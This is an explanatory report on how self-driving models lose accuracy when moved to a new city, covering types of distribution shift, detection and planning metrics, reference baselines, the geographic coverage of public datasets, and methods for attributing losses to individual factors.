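# What changes for a self-driving model between cities, and which changes cost it most

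## What changes when a driving model moves to a new city, and how is the loss measured?

A self-driving model is a program that learns to drive from recordings. It uses data from a car's sensors to work out what is nearby, where those things are heading and what the car should do next. Most of the recordings come from a few cities, and a model usually does worse in a city where none were made. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, say that companies still expand one city at a time mainly because road geometry, traffic rules and behaviour differ between cities.

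Researchers call the city or dataset that a model learns from the source, and the one where they test it the target. Any difference between the two sets of data is a distribution shift. A move usually changes several things at once. The car in the new city may carry different sensors, and the people who labelled its recordings may have followed different rules. The cars on the road, weather, laws and driving habits also differ.

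### From sensors to a planned path

The classic design is a pipeline. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the scene. A detection stage turns the recording into a list of objects, a prediction stage estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds, and a planning stage picks a path for the car. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* and found this split attractive because each stage has a clear job and its failures are fairly easy to interpret. But engineers tune each stage to its own score, which may have little to do with good driving.

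In end-to-end models, all the stages are trained together with the final path as the goal, but most of these models keep some intermediate steps. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid in commercial service. One part fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and other features. Another uses these to predict what other road users will do, draw a detailed map and generate paths, which a separate onboard layer checks. So it is still reasonable to ask which stages get worse in a new city, whichever design a company uses.

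A different lidar or low winter sun changes the sensor data. Longer cars and unfamiliar vehicles make detection harder, and less frequent yielding makes it harder to predict what other drivers will do. A new traffic law can make the plan wrong even when all the earlier stages work. Errors in one stage also affect later ones. If the detector places a parked van a metre too far into the lane, even a good planner will brake for it.

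### Three kinds of shift

Let x be the input, such as a camera image, and y the correct answer, such as "cyclist" or "wait". P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each answer occurs, and P(y|x) is how likely an answer is for a given input. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) found that researchers were using the same names for different things, and proposed definitions based on these probabilities.

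In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relationship between input and answer, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, a car in orange afternoon light is still labeled a car, but the detector has trained on few cars that look like that.

Prior probability shift is a change in how often each class occurs, P(y), while the objects within each class look the same as before. If nearly every distant two-wheeler in the training city was a motorcycle, a detector could learn to label blurry two-wheelers "motorcycle", which would be a bad guess in a city full of cyclists. Many authors call this label shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses that name and gives the example of a new class appearing that was absent from the training data.

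Concept shift means that the same input has a different correct answer in the new city, so P(y|x) differs. For example, a car turning right at a red light with an empty crossing should stop and then go where the law allows a turn on red, but should wait elsewhere. If no sign marks the difference, the image doesn't show which rule applies, and more driving data from the first city would only teach the model that city's rule.

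Real moves between cities don't fit these definitions neatly. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the case where both the inputs and their relationship to the correct answer change, because they consider it rare and too hard to solve, but it is probably the normal case between two cities. *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) lists six types of shift, then argues that noticing a shift matters more in practice than naming it, because nobody can fully observe the process that generates driving data. That is sensible for a car on the road, but the type of shift still matters when working out why a model failed. A wider range of source images may fix a failure caused by different lighting, but not one caused by different traffic laws. Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that full generalisation across all environments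 is not appropriate, because some differences call for different behaviour.

### Scoring a detector

A detector reports each object as a 3D box, which gives its position, size and heading. Most benchmarks check this box against the labelled one using intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. KITTI, a German dataset whose rules much of the field has adopted, requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists, according to cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*.

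Average precision (AP) turns these verdicts into a score from 0 to 100. Suppose a street has ten cars, and a detector finds eight of them but also reports two that do not exist. Its recall (the share of real cars found) is 80%, and so is its precision (the share of reported cars that are real). The detector gives every box a confidence score, and accepting boxes with lower scores finds more cars but adds false alarms. AP averages precision over the full range of recall. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) follows KITTI's protocol and averages precision at 40 evenly spaced recall levels.

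Benchmarks often report AP twice, once in 3D and once in bird's-eye view (BEV), which looks straight down and ignores height. The two scores can differ widely. For example, a detector trained on smaller cars might draw a box of 4 by 1.8 by 1.5 m inside the true box of a pickup 5 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.8 m high. From above, the boxes share 7.2 of 9 square metres, an IoU of 0.8, and the detection counts. In 3D they share 10.8 of 16.2 cubic metres, an IoU of 0.67, and it is a miss. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that a detector trained on KITTI scored 45.2 in BEV but 11.9 in 3D on unobstructed nearby cars in Waymo's American dataset. They suspected that car height was hard to get right.

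The nuScenes dataset, from Boston and Singapore, matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground instead of by IoU. *nuScenes* (2019) explains that a small error in position can reduce a pedestrian's IoU to zero. The benchmark computes AP at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m and averages the four (*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, 2026). A box centred 0.6 m from the pedestrian's centre therefore fails at 0.5 m and passes at the other three distances. Size errors go into a separate measure, which is part of a combined score along with errors in heading, speed and other properties. This matters a great deal for transfer, because a detector that finds every car in the new city but gets every size wrong could keep its nuScenes AP and lose most of its KITTI-style AP.

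### Scoring a planner

The simplest test of a planner compares its path with the one a human driver took in the recording. L2 error is the average distance between the two paths. If the human was 20 m ahead after two seconds and the planner planned to be 19 m ahead in the same lane, the error at that moment is 1 m. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that would have hit something in the recorded scene. In *RoCA* (2025), the planner SparseDrive, trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, had an L2 error of 0.544 m and a collision rate of 0.114%.

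L2 error and collision rate can't substitute for each other. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) also moves a SparseDrive model from Boston to Singapore, and reports results by district. L2 error was nearly the same in One-North (1.06 m) and Queenstown (1.08 m), but the collision rate was 0.45% in one and 0.10% in the other. These L2 errors are about twice the one in *RoCA* for the same planner and pair of cities. Differences in training, test scenes or averaging might explain the gap, so comparing such numbers across papers is risky.

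A deeper problem with L2 is that planners can do well on recorded scenes by relying on the car's own speed and heading, with little use of what is around it, according to work cited by Guan and colleagues. In the comparison in *RoCA*, AD-MLP, a small network that uses the car's own motion and no camera images, matched the camera-based planner PARA-Drive on the full nuScenes test, with an L2 error of 0.66 m. On a targeted subset of scenes, its collision rate was 1.40%, against 0.24% for PARA-Drive. Such a planner might look robust to a change of city because it makes so little use of its surroundings.

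A closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, lets the model's actions change what happens next. If the car drifts towards the kerb, it has to continue from there, so small errors can build up. Tests on fixed recordings don't capture this build-up, and they also penalise safe paths that differ from the human's. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues measure the closed-loop success rate, the share of nine-second scenarios in which the car gets close enough to its goal in time. Their Boston-trained model succeeded in 42.25% of Singapore scenarios. It left the road in 36.0%, sometimes with a collision as well, and in 20.5% its only failure was running out of time. The simulator supplies the positions of roads and vehicles directly, so none of these failures comes from sensors or detection.

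### Why a loss needs a reference

All of these are examples of zero-shot transfer, which means testing a model in the target with no training on target data. The fair way to measure the loss is to compare the model's target score with an in-target reference, the score of the same kind of model trained on target data. Subtracting the target score from the home score is often misleading, because the target may simply be harder. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, gives an example from wheat counting. A program that counts wheat heads may do worse on another continent because the plants there stand closer together, and a program trained on that continent would struggle too.

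Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a detector on KITTI that scored 82.5 on KITTI itself (3D AP, unobstructed cars within 30 m). The other datasets they used are American, except for the Singapore part of nuScenes.

| Target | KITTI-trained model | In-target reference | Drop from home score | Loss against reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 27.7 | 57.8 | 54.8 | 30.1 |
| nuScenes | 13.3 | 38.1 | 69.2 | 24.8 |
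| Lyft | 51.8 | 87.3 | 30.7 | 35.5 |
| Waymo | 11.9 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 73.4 |

Judged by the drop from home, nuScenes and Waymo look equally bad and Lyft looks mild. Against the reference, nuScenes has the smallest loss of the four. Even a detector trained on nuScenes does poorly there, perhaps because its lidar has only 32 beams. A naive comparison can get the sign wrong as well. The nuScenes-trained detector rose from 73.4 at home to 89.0 on Lyft in BEV, which looks like a gain from moving until one sees that a Lyft-trained detector reached 90.2. (A reference corrects for difficulty only. These datasets also differ in equipment and labels, so the losses are not yet losses due to place.)

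Some cities can be harder to drive in than others. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) trained five driving policies on different sets of maps and gave each a safety score from 0 to 1. The policies averaged 0.544 in Las Vegas and 0.82 to 0.83 in the other cities from the same dataset. Their Las Vegas scores were almost identical, even though one policy had trained only there. If just one of the other four had been tested, its drop of nearly 0.3 would have looked like an effect of moving to a new city. Map errors can also lower scores. Low scores for realistic driving in Boston came largely from faulty road edges in the converted maps, which made even the human drivers appear to be off the road.

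Many papers on city transfer don't include a reference model trained in the target city. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* compares errors of 1.06 to 1.32 m in Singapore with 0.61 m in Boston, but has no Singapore-trained model for comparison. Part of that gap could exist because Singapore is harder to drive in. The usual reason given for omitting the reference is a lack of target data, since a fair reference needs about as much target data as the source model had source data. *WILDS* suggests training the reference on a mixture of source and target data instead.

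The measured loss also depends on how well the reference model was trained. In the Singapore simulations, a model trained on 3,200 local scenarios succeeded 55.49% of the time, which puts the loss from moving the Boston model there at about 13 points. But Wang, Rahmani and colleagues got success rates of 87% to 94% by letting the Boston model practise in simulation on Singapore's map. The local model was evidently far from the best possible, so 13 points may well understate the loss.

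### The factors

Ullrich and colleagues group the changes by origin, separating vehicle bodies and sensors from infrastructure, law, culture and ethics. Sorting them by stage and kind of shift is a more direct guide to the errors they cause. Several changes involve more than one kind of shift. For example, a longer lens changes the image and also means that a car of the same height in pixels is farther away.

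| Factor | What changes physically | Stage it hits first | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Nothing on the street; annotators follow other rules on what to label and how to draw the box | Detection, in both training and scoring | Correct answer |
| Lidar | Number and spacing of beams, height and angle of the sensor | Sensors | Inputs |
| Cameras | Focal length, height and angle | Sensors | Inputs; correct answer if the model does not know the lens |
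| Car size | Length, width and height of typical vehicles | Detection | Mix of answers |
| Unfamiliar objects | Local vehicles, signs and animals | Detection | Mix of answers, including new classes |
| Climate, light and vegetation | Sun angle, rain, snow, leaf cover | Sensors | Inputs |
| Road layout and side of the road | Lane widths, junction shapes, direction of traffic | Prediction and planning | Inputs; correct answer for the side of the road |
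| Traffic rules | Often nothing visible; sometimes signs and markings | Planning | Correct answer |
| Behaviour of road users | Gaps, speeds, yielding, crossing habits | Prediction | Mix of answers; correct answer where the same posture precedes a different move |

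## Which cities and countries do public driving datasets cover?

Researchers outside the car companies can measure how much worse a model performs after moving to a new city only if data from both cities is public. For 3D detection, this leaves few pairs of cities to compare. The five datasets that Wang, Chen and colleagues compared all have labelled 3D boxes, and together they cover nine cities: Karlsruhe, Singapore and seven in the United States. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (Yoo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that three of the five (KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset) still dominate research, and that even work on driving in new cities mostly relies on the same few standard datasets.

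### The main datasets

*CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) compares the places, hours and lighting of 30 driving datasets. Most of the hours below come from that paper, and most of the details on lidar and rain come from Wang, Chen and colleagues. The last two rows rely on what the datasets' owners published. The chip company NVIDIA released one. A fleet of German driving-school cars recorded the other, L2D, which Yaak describes in *LeRobot goes to driving school*.

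| Dataset | Year | Places | Sensors | Amount | Weather and night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 2012 | Karlsruhe and nearby countryside | Stereo cameras, 64-beam lidar | 6 h | Clear, day only |
| nuScenes | 2019 | Boston, Singapore | 6 cameras, 32-beam lidar, radar | 5.6 h | Rain, night |
| Waymo Open (Perception) | 2019 | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 5 cameras, 5 lidars | 11.3 h | Rain, night |
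| Argoverse 1 (3D Tracking) | 2019 | Miami, Pittsburgh | 9 cameras, two stacked 32-beam lidars | 0.5 to 0.9 h | Night, no rain |
| Lyft Level 5 | 2019 | Palo Alto | 7 cameras, 3 lidars | 18,634 frames | Clear, day only |
| Argoverse 2 (Sensor) | 2021 | Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, Washington | Surround and stereo cameras, lidar | 4.2 to 5.6 h | Night |
| nuPlan | 2021 | Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas, Singapore | Cameras, lidar | 1,200 h | Not stated |
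| ONCE | 2021 | Cities not listed; 200 km² of driving areas | 7 cameras, lidar | 144 h | Rain, night |
| Zenseact Open Dataset | 2023 | 14 European countries | Front camera, lidar | 9.7 h of video | Night |
| IDD-X | 2024 | Hyderabad region | Front and rear cameras | 85 h | Varied weather, night |
| L2D | 2025 | 30 German cities | 6 cameras, GPS | 5,000+ h | Rain, snow; dawn to dusk |
| NVIDIA Physical AI | 2025 | 2,500+ cities in the US and 24 EU countries | 7 cameras, lidar, up to 10 radars | 1,727 h | Rain, snow, fog, night |

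IDD-X is one of several India Driving Dataset releases. Another, IDD-CRS, has 90 hours of dashcam video, but Alam and colleagues found it listed as private. The L2D total comes from an early version of its announcement, *LeRobot goes to driving school* (2025). Yaak planned to release the data in stages.

Sources disagree on some of these details. *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Vasudevan, Peri and colleagues, 2024) gives 1,300 hours for nuPlan, a minor difference. The disagreement about weather matters more. *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists Waymo and nuScenes as clear-weather data and uses a separate set from Kirkland for rain, but Wang, Chen and colleagues record rain in both Waymo and nuScenes. "Clear" probably means "mostly clear", but anyone who took it literally could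 blame a new city for errors that rain caused.

Hours of recording are also a poor guide to the amount of labelled data. KITTI's detection benchmark, which hundreds of papers have used, has only 14,999 separate frames, about half of them reserved for testing.

### Which regions are missing

Yoo and colleagues made the largest count of driving datasets. They searched more than 26,000 papers that cite at least one of five well-known driving datasets, used a language model to pick out those that seemed to present new real-world recordings, and checked its choices by hand. They found 647 papers from 2012 to 2026 (their appendix gives 642), with recordings from nearly 50 countries and every inhabited continent. About three quarters of the world's countries have no dataset in this count. The search would have missed data released without a paper and papers that cite none of the five datasets, so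 real coverage is probably somewhat wider.

China has produced the most datasets in this count, but American and German datasets receive most of the citations. Yoo and colleagues suggest that limits on access and licensing partly explain why researchers abroad use Chinese data less. Their ranking of countries covers all kinds of driving data, so it doesn't show how many datasets with 3D labels each country has.

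Smaller surveys show a similar imbalance. In *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024), 40 of 191 datasets came from the United States, and western Europe and East Asia made up much of the rest. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) examined 78 camera datasets for road safety, 59 of which listed a country. European countries appeared 52 times, Asian countries 29 times (including China 19 times), North American countries 22 times and Australia three times. No countries in Africa, South America or Central Asia appeared.

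Some of those 78 datasets show only road damage or come from fixed street cameras, so the survey is only a rough guide to driving data. It includes no datasets from Africa or South America, which is consistent with the larger count. Recordings from both continents exist, but they are so rare that a survey of 78 datasets could miss them.

Few public driving datasets cover South and Southeast Asia. Besides IDD-X, India has METEOR, a dataset of dense, mixed traffic, and one of the little-used datasets that Yoo and colleagues point to contains lidar scans of Vietnamese streets. However, transfer experiments that include the region usually use data from Singapore, because nuScenes and nuPlan both contain drives recorded there. Singapore is a poor substitute for Hanoi or Manila, where motorbikes make up much more of the traffic.

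Data on how road users behave has the same gap. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), the main datasets come from a few American and European cities and Singapore. A model trained on American highways might therefore produce implausible behaviour on a crowded South Asian street, and there is little public data to test this.

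### Raw video and 3D labels

Video from ordinary dashcams is much easier to find. Alam and colleagues catalogued 36,204 hours of driving footage on YouTube, from 10,538 places in 238 countries and territories. Southeast Asia is well covered, with 876 hours from Hanoi, 794 from Manila and 475 from Jakarta. Africa is poorly covered, with 1,075 hours for the whole continent, which is less than Chicago has. All of South America has less than London, and Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean have a few hundred hours combined.

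A detection program drew two-dimensional boxes around cars, people and other objects in each video segment. Scoring a new detector against these boxes would partly measure how closely its output matches the first program's. Alam and colleagues warn against treating the boxes as hand-checked labels.

A 3D box takes more work because it requires knowing how far away the object is. That usually takes a lidar or carefully calibrated cameras, and web video rarely comes with either. People then have to place the boxes or check them. Huang and colleagues found lidar in only 8 of their 78 datasets. Among the datasets in the table with 3D boxes, Zenseact's covers the most countries, 14, all in Europe.

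A dataset can also test a model with questions about a scene instead of asking it for boxes. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) contains 5,053 human-checked questions on public recordings from China, Japan, Singapore, the UK, India and the United States. Each country supplies between 14% and 22% of the questions, a much better balance than in any of the 3D datasets. The benchmark can reveal that a model misreads Japanese road signs, but not how accurately it places the objects around it.

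### What coverage can mean

NVIDIA's release covers the most countries of any dataset in the table, but half of its clips are from the United States and another 15% are from Germany. Bulgaria has 954 clips of 20 seconds, or about five hours. The release leaves out Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, the only three EU members where people drive on the left, so a model trained on all 25 of its countries would still have no examples of left-hand traffic.

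The datasets rank differently by hours per city. NVIDIA's 1,727 hours cover at least 2,500 cities, an average of about 40 minutes each. nuPlan has around 300 hours per city, L2D about 170, and nuScenes less than three. Forty minutes is probably enough to show a model what the local taxis and lane markings look like, but it is much less likely to include an ambulance pushing through a traffic jam, or enough merges to show how large a gap local drivers leave.

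Averages can also hide a very uneven spread. In the YouTube collection, 1% of the places supply 69% of the hours, and more than half of the places have only one segment. A random sample of hours would come mostly from big cities, and nearly a third of it would be American. Alam and colleagues provide weights to balance places and countries, but these can't add variety to a town with only one segment.

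Many hours of driving data can also come from a small part of a city. According to *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Waymo's perception data covers 76 square kilometres across its three cities, less than the land area of San Francisco alone. Vasudevan and colleagues note that nuPlan's Las Vegas data has many busy pick-up and drop-off points, and junctions with eight lanes in each direction. A quiet suburb of Las Vegas may have neither. If a planner trained in Boston fails on the Las Vegas data, the change in type of district might be as much the cause as the change of city.

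Huang and colleagues examined 78 driving datasets and found no stated number of cities for 33 of them. Of the other 45, 20 came from a single city. Only five of the 78 explicitly included rural areas, where roads may have no lane markings or lighting.

### What the newer releases leave out

The broadest new datasets save money by including fewer labels. NVIDIA's clips came with the car's own motion, the calibration of every sensor and some machine-made labels. But at release in late 2025, the labels for objects and road elements were still marked as coming soon, so researchers could not use the dataset to score a detector in Greece or Finland unless they labelled the clips themselves.

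L2D leaves out both lidar and object labels by design. Yaak, which built it for end-to-end models, argues that the need for high-quality annotation makes driving datasets hard to scale. L2D's road details, such as the number of lanes and the speed limit, come from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers edit. Yaak deliberately included driving by learners with 10 to 50 hours of experience, but keeps their recordings separate from the instructors' so that a model need not copy the learners' mistakes.

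Detailed maps are still mostly local. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* presents the KITScenes Multimodal dataset, which pairs sensor data with HD maps that record the position of individual lanes and their borders. Recording ran from summer 2025 to spring 2026 to capture the change of seasons. But the current release has only 11.8 hours, all from Karlsruhe, Frankfurt and Sindelfingen, so it adds more data from Germany, which researchers already know well.

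Public datasets also often lack tracks of other road users, meaning records of where each car or pedestrian went from moment to moment. A prediction model can't learn without them. Yoo and colleagues give the example of an Indian dataset that has boxes around vehicles but no tracks, which would make it useless for planning research. Argoverse 1's forecasting data, drawn from 1,006 hours of driving, has tracks but no camera images, so researchers can use it to test prediction but not the detection stage before it.

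These gaps affect what researchers can conclude about neglected regions. Yoo and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5, a recent end-to-end driving model, on recordings from India and from bad weather in northern Europe, with no extra training on either. It misread traffic lights and misjudged which road users to prioritize. The paper reports these failures as examples, without scores or a comparison with a locally trained model. The examples are good evidence that the model has trouble in such scenes, but they don't show how often it fails or how much of the trouble is specific to the place.

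Planners are easier to test across countries than detectors, because the human driver's recorded path needs no labelling. NVIDIA collected its whole dataset with two closely related versions of one vehicle platform, so researchers could train a planner on the German clips and test it on the Greek ones with little change in equipment.

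## How can a loss be traced to one factor?

On Waymo's data, the KITTI-trained detector of Wang, Chen and colleagues scored 73.4 points lower than a detector trained on Waymo. Moving from KITTI to Waymo changed the country from Germany to the United States, the sensors from one lidar to a set of five, and the labelling rules from KITTI's to Waymo's. The 73.4-point gap is the combined effect of all these changes, and the scores alone can't show how much each one contributed, a problem statisticians call confounding.

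Nearly every public dataset has its own cities, sensor rig (the sensors on the car, with their positions and settings) and annotation policy (the rules on what to label and how to draw the boxes). Training a model on one dataset and testing it on another therefore changes all three. Testing on more scenes gives a more precise estimate of the total loss, but doesn't help determine how much of it each factor causes.

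### Why the order of changes matters

Suppose a detector has an average precision (AP) of 80 at home, and researchers could change the rig and the city separately. They might find these scores:

| | Home city | New city |
|---|---|---|
| Home rig | 80 | 70 |
| New rig | 60 | 30 |

The total loss is 50 points. If the rig changes first, AP falls from 80 to 60 and then to 30, so the rig accounts for 20 points and the city for 30. If the city changes first, AP falls from 80 to 70 and then to 30, so the city accounts for 10 points and the rig for 40. Both calculations are correct, but which factor matters more depends on the order of the changes.

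They disagree because each change increases the loss from the other. Separately, the changes lower the score by 20 and 10 points, but together they lower it by 50. This could happen if the new lidar is sparser and the new city has unfamiliar vans. The detector might detect a familiar car from a few points, or an unfamiliar van from many points, but miss an unfamiliar van with few points.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, averages the loss from each factor over every order in which the factors can be changed. The rig's share is (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 points and the city's is (30 + 10) / 2 = 20, which add up to the full loss. These shares divide the total fairly, but they don't predict what any particular company will lose. A company that takes its own rig to the new city loses 10 points, although the city's share is 20.

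The method needs a score for every combination of changes. Two factors need four scores, and adding labelling as a third makes it eight. The nine factors listed earlier would need 512. Public datasets usually supply only the 80 and the 30, and those two scores fit any division of the 50-point loss among the factors. Researchers have several ways to measure or estimate the missing scores.

### Same-rig city splits

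A same-rig city split trains a model on data from one city and tests it on data from another city in the same dataset. The usual choice is *nuScenes*, whose data comes from two Renault Zoe cars with identical sensor layouts, driven in Boston and Singapore. In the example, the figure of 70 would come from this design.

Researchers have used the split since at least *xMUDA* (2019), which proposed it for labelling individual lidar points, along with a separate split between day and night. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) calls the test between cities "controlled". The sensors do stay the same, but the paper notes that grid-like roads give way to curved intersections and that traffic drives on the left instead of the right. *LiOn-XA* (2024) notes that object shapes can also differ between the countries. A same-rig split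 can therefore measure the total loss from changing location, but not how much of it comes from any one difference.

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues trained the planner SparseDrive only on Boston scenes, which make up 55.8% of the nuScenes training set. They tested it on unaltered images from Boston and three districts of Singapore.

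| Test location | L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

L2 error (the average distance from the human driver's path) was 1.7 to 2.2 times as high in Singapore as in Boston. The ratio for collisions is far larger but unreliable. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 labelled frames across both cities, so if the Boston scenes came from that set, a rate of 0.01% is about one collision.

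The paper doesn't state whether SparseDrive was trained on the Boston test scenes. If it was, 0.61 m is too low for a home score and the table exaggerates the loss. The collision rate gives some reason to suspect this, because the public version of SparseDrive, trained on both cities, still had a rate of 0.08% on clean images after a small adjustment during the test. But Boston could also be the easier city.

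Singapore's districts differ a lot. L2 error was 0.26 m higher in Holland Village than in One-North, which is more than half the difference between Boston and One-North. The collision rate in Holland Village was five times that in Queenstown. If Fang and colleagues had tested only in Queenstown, moving to Singapore would have looked much safer.

Darkness may explain some of the difference in collision rates between districts. *PreSight* (2024) divides nuScenes by district, and its figures imply that 66 of the 99 night scenes it used came from Holland Village and One-North, the two districts with high collision rates. The other 33 came from Queenstown and Boston's Seaport. Comparing the districts using only daytime scenes would show how much of the difference remains.

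The choice of scenes also affects the results. Fang and colleagues tested the Boston-trained model on Singapore scenes with strong interaction between road users, which made up less than 5% of the Singapore test data. Its L2 error was 0.84 m, lower than in any of the three districts, but its collision rate was 1.15%, more than twice the highest district rate. A test set with a few more of these scenes could therefore make the planner look both more accurate and less safe. *nuScenes* contains 1,000 scenes that its creators picked by hand because they were interesting, so the mix in each city partly reflects their choices.

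The people in the scenes differ too. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) compares pictures of pedestrians from Singapore's Queenstown and Boston's Seaport, taken from nuImages, a companion dataset to nuScenes. Several of the differences came from construction workers near the road in Singapore. This could be a lasting difference between the cities, or there may just have been building sites along the route that year.

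### Both directions, and two ways of scoring

*RoCA* tests SparseDrive-S and VAD-T, small versions of two camera-based planners, on the same pair of cities in both directions. It also gives their scores after fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled data from the target city.

| Planner and direction | Zero-shot L2 | Zero-shot collisions | Fine-tuned L2 | Fine-tuned collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
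| SparseDrive-S, Boston to Singapore | 0.904 m | 0.174% | 0.544 m | 0.114% |
| SparseDrive-S, Singapore to Boston | 1.014 m | 0.241% | 0.671 m | 0.122% |
| VAD-T, Boston to Singapore | 1.245 m | 0.430% | 1.193 m | 0.263% |
| VAD-T, Singapore to Boston | 1.157 m | 0.224% | 1.105 m | 0.190% |

(The 0.544 m and 0.114% given earlier for SparseDrive in Singapore are therefore its scores after fine-tuning, not its zero-shot scores.)

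Neither direction of transfer between Boston and Singapore is clearly harder. SparseDrive-S had a larger zero-shot error in Boston, while VAD-T had a larger one in Singapore. *RoCA* doesn't report how models trained in one city score in that same city, so the fine-tuned scores are the closest available reference for performance in the target city. SparseDrive-S's zero-shot error was 0.36 m higher than its fine-tuned error in Singapore and 0.34 m higher in Boston, while VAD-T's was only 0.05 m higher in each.

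Training VAD-T on Singapore data with the RoCA method reduced its error there to 0.946 m, so ordinary fine-tuning had left a lot of room for improvement. Against that better reference, VAD-T's loss in Singapore is 0.30 m, so the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning doesn't show that VAD-T copes better with a new city.

The two directions of transfer also differ in how much a small amount of data from the new city helps. Fine-tuning SparseDrive-S on a random 5% of the Boston data cut its error there from 1.014 to 0.767 m, while the same share of Singapore data only cut it from 0.904 to 0.891 m. A planner has to learn different things in each direction, even though the differences between the cities are the same.

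RoCA's 0.904 m is not comparable with the 1.06 to 1.32 m that Fang and colleagues found, even though both are for SparseDrive going from Boston to Singapore. One reason is that L2 error depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a planned path is off by 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 2.0 m at half-second steps. One rule averages the errors at one, two and three seconds (0.3, 1.0 and 2.0 m), which gives 1.1 m. Another averages all the errors up to each of those times (0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 m) and then averages those three results, which gives 0.53 m, about half the first score for the same path.

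Scores also differ within the paper by Fang and colleagues, where the public SparseDrive gets 1.13 m on clean images in a table scored at exact times and about 0.6 m in another. *RoCA* uses a standardised scoring method because earlier papers also differed in how finely they divided the ground into grid cells and how they treated invalid frames. Scoring may not fully explain the gap, since a SparseDrive trained on both cities gets 0.65 m in *RoCA*, close to the 0.6 m figure. The training and the choice of test scenes could also differ.

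### Changing one thing in a simulator

A simulator can change the rig without changing the city, or the other way round. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to send a car towards a stop sign, then repeats the run with one change at a time, such as different weather or an obstructed view. The road and the car's speed and direction stay the same, so any new error must come from the change.

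*Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a larger change, between a car's viewpoint and a roadside sensor's. In generated data, this change reduced the performance of camera detectors more than that of lidar detectors, because lidar points preserve more of the scene's 3D structure when the sensor moves. Researchers can test smaller changes, such as a difference in camera height, in the same way.

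Tests that change one thing at a time can miss the effect of several changes together. In the AP example, they would show a loss of 20 points from the rig and 10 from the city, leaving the other 20 unexplained. A simulator can also run the combined case, but testing every combination doubles the number of runs with each added factor.

A more basic weakness is that simulated images differ from real ones. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 15 Beijing intersections in CARLA, matched the simulated sensors to those of nuScenes, and trained BEVFormer, a camera-based detector, on the simulated images. It scored 0.632 on vehicles in the simulator but 0.129 on nuScenes. The same kind of detector trained on real nuScenes images scored 0.591 on nuScenes.

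Yu and colleagues attribute most of this loss to differences in the sensor data, such as image processing and compression, and the rest to differences in the surroundings. They may be right, but their test doesn't show it. It moved the detector from simulated to real images and from Beijing to Boston and Singapore at once, so it can't separate the two effects any better than a test between two real datasets could. Still, if moving from simulated to real images causes a loss this large, a factor that lowers the detector's score by five points in CARLA could lower it by two or fifteen on a real street. Simulation is better evidence that a factor can cause errors than of how many it causes in practice.

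### Thinning and resampling real data

Researchers can also edit real recordings so that one factor matches the target. For example, deleting every second beam from a 64-beam lidar scan produces something close to a 32-beam scan of the same street, with the same cars and labels. Any difference in a detector's score between the two versions comes from the missing points. Researchers can likewise rescale labelled cars to local sizes or mirror a map, as Wang, Rahmani and colleagues did to turn Singapore's left-hand traffic into right-hand traffic.

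Deleting beams from a real lidar scan keeps the detail of the real world, but it mostly works in one direction, because nobody can recover points that a sparse lidar never recorded. A thinned scan also keeps the original sensor's height, noise and field of view, so it isn't quite what a real 32-beam lidar would have recorded. The loss measured after thinning is therefore only an estimate of the loss from changing the sensor.

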